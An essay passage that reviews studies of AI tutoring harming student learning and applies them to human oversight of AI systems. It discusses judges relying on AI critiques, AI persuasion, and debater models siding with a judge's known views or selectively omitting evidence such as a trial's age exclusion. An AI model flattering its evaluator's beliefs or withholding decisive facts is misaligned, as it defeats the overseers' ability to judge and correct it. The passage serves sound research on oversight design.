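Dependence on help is hard to see while the help is available, so an experiment has to remove the help. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) describes such an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. One group practised mathematics with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, another with GPT Tutor, which gave hints instead of answers, and a third without AI. The sessions covered about 15 percent of the year's curriculum. All three groups then took an exam without AI.

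The table compares the two groups of students with AI to the group without it, using figures from the first version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, and the published abstract.

| Tool | Marks in practice, with AI | Marks in the exam, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

These are relative differences, so a student who would otherwise have scored 50 in the exam would score about 41.5 after practising with GPT Base. Anyone who saw only the practice marks would have concluded that GPT Base was helping. Bastani and colleagues think students used it as a crutch and skipped the work they would have learned from.

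GPT Tutor prevented most of the harm, but the large improvement during practice brought no clear improvement on the exam. Besides giving hints, the tutor differed from GPT Base because its instructions contained the correct solutions and teachers' advice on common mistakes, which made it less likely to mislead students. The experiment therefore supports combining hints with this information, not using hints alone.

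Studies from 2026 mostly find that AI help can reduce learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had programmers learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant understood the library less well afterwards and were not significantly faster on average. But those who used it in ways that kept them thinking, such as asking for explanations, learned about as much as people without it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a June 2026 working paper that had not been peer reviewed, reports similar problems in students' mathematics work, according to FutureEd.

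Other studies show that AI help can teach people when its designer restricts it. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help on mathematics skills*, 274 people practised mathematics, some with help written in advance that included worked solutions. Those who saw ChatGPT's hints improved by 17 percent, compared with 1.85 percent for those with no help. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, a study of AI-supported mentoring for disadvantaged students, found that a system could help students manage their own learning when its rules stopped it from giving answers. These studies don't contradict Bastani's, because neither gave students an unrestricted chatbot. Since the worked solutions included the answers, seeing an answer doesn't seem to prevent learning by itself. The harm may come from handing the work over to the chatbot, as older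 research on scaffolding would predict.

A judge's dependence on help matters when the help is wrong, or when it comes from a copy of the system she is supervising, which shares that system's blind spots. If the help were always available and always good, her dependence might not matter as it would for a student. Supervising an AI system also takes the skills needed to use one well, and in Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails Generative AI Can Harm Education*, Hamsa Bastani worries that people who rely on generative AI tools won't build those skills.

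Models can rely on help too. The gpt-oss judge that Elasky and colleagues tested checked much less for itself once it had a critique to read. A model whose parameters stay fixed will check as before when the critique is gone, but a person who has relied on critiques for a year may not. A test equivalent to Bastani's exam would give human judges some cases with known answers and no help, both at the start and after months of assisted work, and compare their scores with those of judges who had worked without help.

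### Whoever simplifies also selects

The case for tailoring an argument to its evaluator is that people can't judge what they can't follow. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists five bottlenecks in human supervision, including limited attention and the difficulty of checking work beyond one's own expertise. Both get worse if the system doesn't adapt to its reader. An untailored argument can still sway the evaluator. A pharmacist who receives forty pages of trial data at the end of a shift will still approve or reject a proposed change, and she may go by how confident the summary sounds.

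The objection to a summary is that its author decides what goes into it. Suppose the system reduces those forty pages to three true sentences, each of which the pharmacist can check against the data. But the summary omits that the trial excluded patients over 70, and her patient is 82. She would find nothing wrong by checking each sentence separately. The test therefore has to measure whether her final verdicts are correct, over many cases in which the change is sometimes safe and sometimes not.

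The people who most need an argument simplified may also be the easiest to persuade. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. The difference is modest, but it is some evidence against relying on weaker judges to resist persuasion on their own.

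A system can adapt its argument to a judge's ability by defining terms, taking smaller steps or choosing a familiar example, which requires knowing what the judge can follow. It can also adapt to what the judge already believes. This is more dangerous, because the system will then tell each judge what she already thinks, in words she finds easy to follow. In Carro's 2025 study, the researchers told debater models about a judge whose views conflicted with the models' own and let them pick a side. The models tended to pick the judge's side.

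In their 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues hid the judges' beliefs from the debaters. A developer could do the same by telling the system only about the judge's training and how much time she has. A system trained on one group's verdicts can still learn what that group believes, but hiding the judge's beliefs would at least stop it from fitting its case to a particular person.

The other protection is to let someone with an opposing interest add what the first system left out. In the pharmacist's case, an opponent would only have to write that the trial excluded patients over 70. Michael and colleagues' human judges benefited from having an opponent, because many of their mistakes with a lone consultant came from evidence the consultant had withheld. But an opponent is selective too, and will mention an omission only if it expects this to sway the judge. If judges regularly ignore a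 point about who took part in a trial, two debaters trained on their verdicts will both learn to leave it out.
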